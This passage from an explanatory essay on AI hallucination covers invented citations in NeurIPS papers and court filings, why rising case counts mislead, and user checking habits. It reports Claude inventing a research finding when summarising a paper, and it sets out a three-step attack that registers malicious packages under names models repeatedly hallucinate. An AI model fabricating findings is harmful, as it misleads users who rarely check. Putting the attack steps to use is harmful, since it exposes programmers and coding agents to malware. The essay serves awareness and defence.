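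In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented references in about 50 of them (about 1%). Unlike a list of cases, this check gives a rate, but the rate varies by source and this one covers a single conference. GPTZero also benefits commercially from finding such errors.

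### Why more cases need not mean worse models

The number of recorded cases depends on how often models make things up, how many people use AI, and how many errors somebody catches. The table uses invented figures for court filings in two years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 500 |
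| Share of those that reach the database | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 200 |

Recorded cases rise tenfold, even though a filing written with AI is only a quarter as likely as before to contain an invented citation. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude the models had become much worse.

Continued use of older models also makes these records harder to interpret. If an old model writes a tenth of filings and invents citations in 3% of them, while a new model writes the rest and invents citations in 0.1%, the old model produces more than three quarters of the filings with invented citations. Court decisions also come months after the filings, so a count from late 2026 partly reflects models from 2025 or earlier.

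Case lists also miss many errors. An opponent may not check a citation, the parties may settle before anyone does, or the judge may ignore the problem. In most other work, nobody is looking for mistakes. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study did not examine memory and contains no such number. He caught the error only because the paper was his, and nobody would have recorded it if he had not written about it.

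A list of cases can still show that a kind of error happens in serious work, what consequences it has, and which checks failed to stop it. Estimating how often the error happens requires a sample that also includes filings, papers and answers without errors.

### Invented software packages

Some fabrications can be turned into weapons. Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI, for the language Python, where anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can use this as follows:

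1. Ask a model many programming questions and note which non-existent packages it recommends.
2. Register one of those names and upload malicious code under it.
3. Wait for the model to recommend the same name to someone else, who installs it.

The attack works only if models invent the same names repeatedly. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested this with 16 models and 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names in the samples, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for models with published weights. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the invented names appeared again in all ten attempts.

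Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, uploaded an empty software package under a name that AI models repeatedly hallucinated, and people downloaded it thousands of times. An attacker could have used the same name to distribute malicious code.

The models in the study are now old, and the retest by Queen and Zou found the problem had weakened but not disappeared. Its consequences may be more serious now in one respect, because coding agents can install packages themselves, with no programmer to notice an unfamiliar name. A program can easily check whether a package exists, but that check offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. A safer system would install only packages from an approved list.

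The answer-twice test would not help either, because the names most valuable to an attacker are those that a model repeats every time.

### How often people check

An error does less harm if the user catches it, but evidence suggests that many users don't check. In a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. People may misremember or underreport such habits, and not checking is riskier for a drug dose than for an email draft.

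Records of behaviour do not depend on what people remember. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without one. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, since some people will have known the answer already or looked elsewhere. But links give little protection against answers that their sources do not support if almost nobody opens them.

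Checking also takes time the AI was supposed to save. Illingworth asks for the original source of every fact he plans to repeat, which takes him about two minutes per fact. At that pace, a report with 200 claims would take almost seven hours to check.
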